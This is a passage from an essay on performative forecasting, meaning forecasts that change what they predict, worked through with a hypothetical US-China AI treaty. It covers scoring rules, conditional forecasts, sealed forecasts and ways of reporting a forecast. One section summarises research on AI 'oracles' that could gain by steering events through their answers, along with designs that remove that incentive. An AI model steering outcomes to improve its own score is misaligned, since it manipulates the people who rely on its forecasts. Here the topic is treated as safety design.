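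Chan proposes paying forecasters a fixed salary and fining them if an audit shows that they misreported, which removes the reward for steering events. This could suit a professional forecasting team whose private notes an auditor could read, but nobody can compare a treaty forecast with the true probability. Chan also sees no obvious way to fine an algorithm.

Different scoring rules can help a little. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, for questions with two outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, some rules keep the best-scoring forecast as close as we like to the true probability. But these rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might stand to earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. For three or more outcomes, such as a treaty, a non-binding statement or neither, no rule can make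 the error as small as we like.

Most people who forecast treaties have no such influence. One user among fifty barely moves the median on Metaculus, so she has little to gain by misreporting. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that when every trader in a market is small, the price settles close to a self-consistent forecast, and which one it settles near doesn't depend on any trader's score. This condition fails in a thin market, where a single trader may hold most of the contracts. The incentive problem is most serious for a single famous forecaster or a widely read AI system trained for accuracy.

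### Conditional forecasts

Conditional forecasts avoid part of the problem by separating what people do from what happens as a result. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses the example of Covid. Suppose a large outbreak is certain without social distancing and impossible with it, and the government imposes distancing whenever the forecast chance of an outbreak is above 50%. A forecast of 80% is wrong because the government acts, and a forecast of 20% is wrong because it doesn't. The conditional forecast "100% without distancing, 0% with it" is correct either way.

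They call a target *forecast-invariant* if, once we know whether the condition holds, also knowing the published forecast wouldn't change our estimate of the event's chance. Climate scientists use the same idea when they project temperatures under different levels of emissions.

A forecaster could publish two estimates of the chance of a treaty: 15% if campaign groups spend at least $20 million a year until 2035, and 8% if they spend less. Her forecast may discourage a funder and cause spending to fall below $20 million, but the 8% estimate will still be right if the forecast affects the treaty only through campaign spending.

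The forecasts would no longer be right if publication also affected the outcome in another way. Suppose the foreign minister reads the 15% forecast, decides that the talks are going nowhere and halves her delegation. The chance might now be 10% even if the campaign groups spend their $20 million. The forecaster could add conditions for the size of the delegation and for whether AI companies are racing to finish their models. With three levels for each of the three conditions, she would have 27 forecasts, of which at most one would be tested. Boeken and colleagues proved that if we know only which things affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the conditions cover every route by which publication affects the outcome.

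A hidden common cause is harder to notice. Suppose relations between the US and China are equally likely to turn out good or bad. A treaty has a 30% chance if they are good and 5% if they are bad, and campaigning makes no difference. Campaigners work hard 80% of the time when relations are good and 20% when they are bad, because good relations give them hope. The chance of a treaty is then 25% if there is hard campaigning and 10% if there isn't.

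A conditional market that priced this perfectly would show 25 cents for a treaty with hard campaigning and 10 cents without it. A funder would probably conclude that campaigning adds 15 percentage points to the chance of a treaty, when it adds nothing. The traders would have made no mistake, because they are pricing how likely a treaty is in worlds with hard campaigning, not what the campaigning would cause.

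Publishing those prices could also make them wrong. If seeing the 25% led every campaigner to work hard whatever the state of relations, hard campaigning would no longer be a sign of good relations, and the chance of a treaty given hard campaigning would fall to 17.5%. So forecast-invariance can fail even when publication affects nothing except campaigning. To learn what her money would cause, a funder would have to choose some grants by lottery, so that they didn't depend on whether relations were good. That may be possible for dozens of small campaigns, but not for one treaty.

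Conditional forecasts also give forecasters another way to gain from misreporting. Suppose a foundation will fund whichever of two campaigns has the higher forecast. Campaign A has a 50% chance of success and campaign B has a 25% chance. An honest forecaster gets A funded and can expect a Brier score of 0.25. If she says that A has only a 20% chance, the foundation funds B, and her honest 25% for B improves her expected score to about 0.19. A platform such as Metaculus wouldn't score her false forecast for A, because it annuls forecasts whose condition didn't occur. The example is adapted from Boeken and colleagues, who also proved that ordinary scoring rules can't rule out such misreporting in general, even with forecast-invariance.

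They offer two ways round this. One is to pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy. A treaty forecaster paid this way would share her client's goals, which the client may want but a newspaper reader may not. The other is to grade only the error part of the Brier score by subtracting the unpredictable part, so that forecasts of 2%, 20% and 70% on the S-shaped curve would all score zero. That requires estimating the true chance from at least two outcomes under each condition, and a question about a US-China treaty by 2035 has only one.

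Forecasters can also shorten the forecast period. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid researchers who forecast only a short time ahead, before new health policies could have much effect. A treaty forecaster could ask whether the two governments will hold another round of talks within a month, which leaves readers little time to influence the outcome. But a funder deciding on a two-year grant needs forecasts that extend to 2035.

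### Forecasts that nobody reads in time

A sealed forecast can't discourage anybody before the event. The forecaster writes her number in a file, publishes a digital fingerprint of the file (a short code that would change if she altered the text) and releases the file in 2035. She should add random characters to the file, since a reader could otherwise work out the fingerprint of every number from 0% to 100% and see which one matched. She should also say how many forecasts she has sealed, or she could seal ten and release only the most accurate.

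Sealing a forecast preserves the forecaster's record but loses nearly all the other benefits of publishing it. The foundation officer can't use a number she sees only after the money is spent, other forecasters can't point out a mistake, and nobody learns that the odds have changed. If the forecaster shows the number privately to officials, it can affect the outcome through them, and the public can't check what they read. Metaculus lets users create private questions and invite up to 19 other people, which would suit a small advisory group but has the same weakness.

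Armstrong and O'Rorke's *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes a way to publish most answers from an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions, without giving it an incentive to steer events. A random process occasionally hides an answer from everyone, and the oracle is scored only on those occasions. Since an answer that nobody reads can't affect the world, the oracle's best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the real world, in which people do read the answer, no longer affects the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no reason to influence it.

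A forecasting platform could copy this method by hiding one treaty forecast in a hundred and paying its forecasters only for the hidden ones. If it asked five treaty questions a decade, it would pay them about once every 200 years on average. The method is better suited to a machine that answers thousands of similar questions than to a platform that asks so few.

The oracle's forecast would also assume that nobody sees it, which is false once it is published. If a treaty has a 10% chance when nobody sees a forecast and a 6% chance once people see "10%", the published forecast is four points too high. This error is harmless if publishing has little effect, but in that case there was little reason to build the oracle.

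Armstrong and O'Rorke add two conditions. First, the system must be able to check the answer even when nobody reads the forecast. For example, asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment anyway. Second, when one oracle's answer is hidden, nobody may ask another oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the other's answer. AI pause questions fail the second condition, because journalists could quote Kalshi or Polymarket if Metaculus hid its number.

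*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a later design that hides answers only in the AI's internal planning model, so no real answers have to be hidden. It adds that people who ask an oracle about future risks want warnings that prevent what they predict. Someone who forecasts a race to finish models before a pause might also want the forecast to prevent that race. But people disagree about whether a treaty should happen, so a forecaster can't assume that all her readers want the same reaction.

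### Ranges, stated effort and pairs of numbers

Ranges are the easiest remedy to add and perhaps the easiest to misread. "Between 4% and 18%" shows readers that forecasters disagree, and it makes a change from 10% to 12% look as unimportant as it probably is. But many readers will react to the middle of the range. A range also can't represent several self-consistent forecasts. If the possible forecasts are 2%, 20% and 70%, "2% to 70%" suggests that the forecaster knows almost nothing, even though she knows exactly how people would react to any number she chose.

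A forecast is more useful to a funder if it states how much campaigning it assumes. If she reads "10%, if campaigning continues at today's level", she can see that the forecast already counts on the existing campaigns, so she is less likely to think that they can manage without her. The assumption is also short enough to fit in a headline if the forecaster puts it in the same sentence as the number. Publishing the forecast could still change the outcome, because officials and companies may react to it too, and the forecast doesn't show how much a larger campaign would help. The forecaster can add estimates for higher and lower spending, but she should say whether they reflect what the spending would cause or what it would be a sign of.

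Forecasters could account for the effect of publication by giving two probabilities, one assuming that nobody reads the forecast and one assuming that people do. The second is hard to estimate. For a thin market, both might be 10%, which would at least show readers that the forecaster has considered the effect and thinks it negligible.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when past data can reveal the effect of a prediction. If a model always gives the same prediction for the same facts, we can't in general separate the prediction's effect from that of the facts. Forecasters raise the odds of a treaty when talks go well, so a treaty that follows high odds doesn't show that the odds helped. The effect can be measured if the predictions contain some randomness, and in certain other cases, such as when a model can give only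 a few distinct answers. The paper considers many predictions about many people, such as a bank's forecasts of which customers will default. A single treaty forecast provides no comparable data, so a second number that accounts for the forecast's effect would be a guess. A forecaster who published both 10% and 9.7% would be claiming to know something that nobody has measured, and would do better to state a rough upper limit on the effect.

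### A note for a treaty forecast

A forecaster can easily state her definitions, her assumptions and a rough limit on the effect of publishing, without skewing or hiding her number. The note below uses invented figures. It puts the assumption about campaigning next to the number, in case a journalist quotes only one line, and it separates the chance of a treaty from the value of working for one.

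> There is a 10% chance of a US-China AI treaty before 1 January 2035, if campaigning and diplomacy continue at today's level. We count any binding agreement between the two governments that limits or monitors AI development, including one that only provides for inspections, but not joint statements or pauses by companies. The 10% is the median of 26 forecasts made in the first week of December 2026, half of which were between 4% and 18%. Our main reasons are that neither government trusts the other to allow proper inspections, and that a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. None of us works for a campaign or holds contracts on this question. We assume that campaign groups will spend about $20 million a year and that neither government will cut its negotiating staff. We think doubling that spending would raise the chance to about 13% and halving it would lower the chance to about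 7%, but we are less sure of these causal estimates than of the 10%. We guess that publishing this forecast changes the chance of a treaty by less than one percentage point in either direction, though nobody has measured this. If we learn that a government or a major funder has changed its plans because of the forecast, we will say so and forecast again. The 10% doesn't show whether your own work on a treaty is worthwhile, because that depends on how much your work would change the chance, which may be a lot when the chance is low and only a little when it is high.
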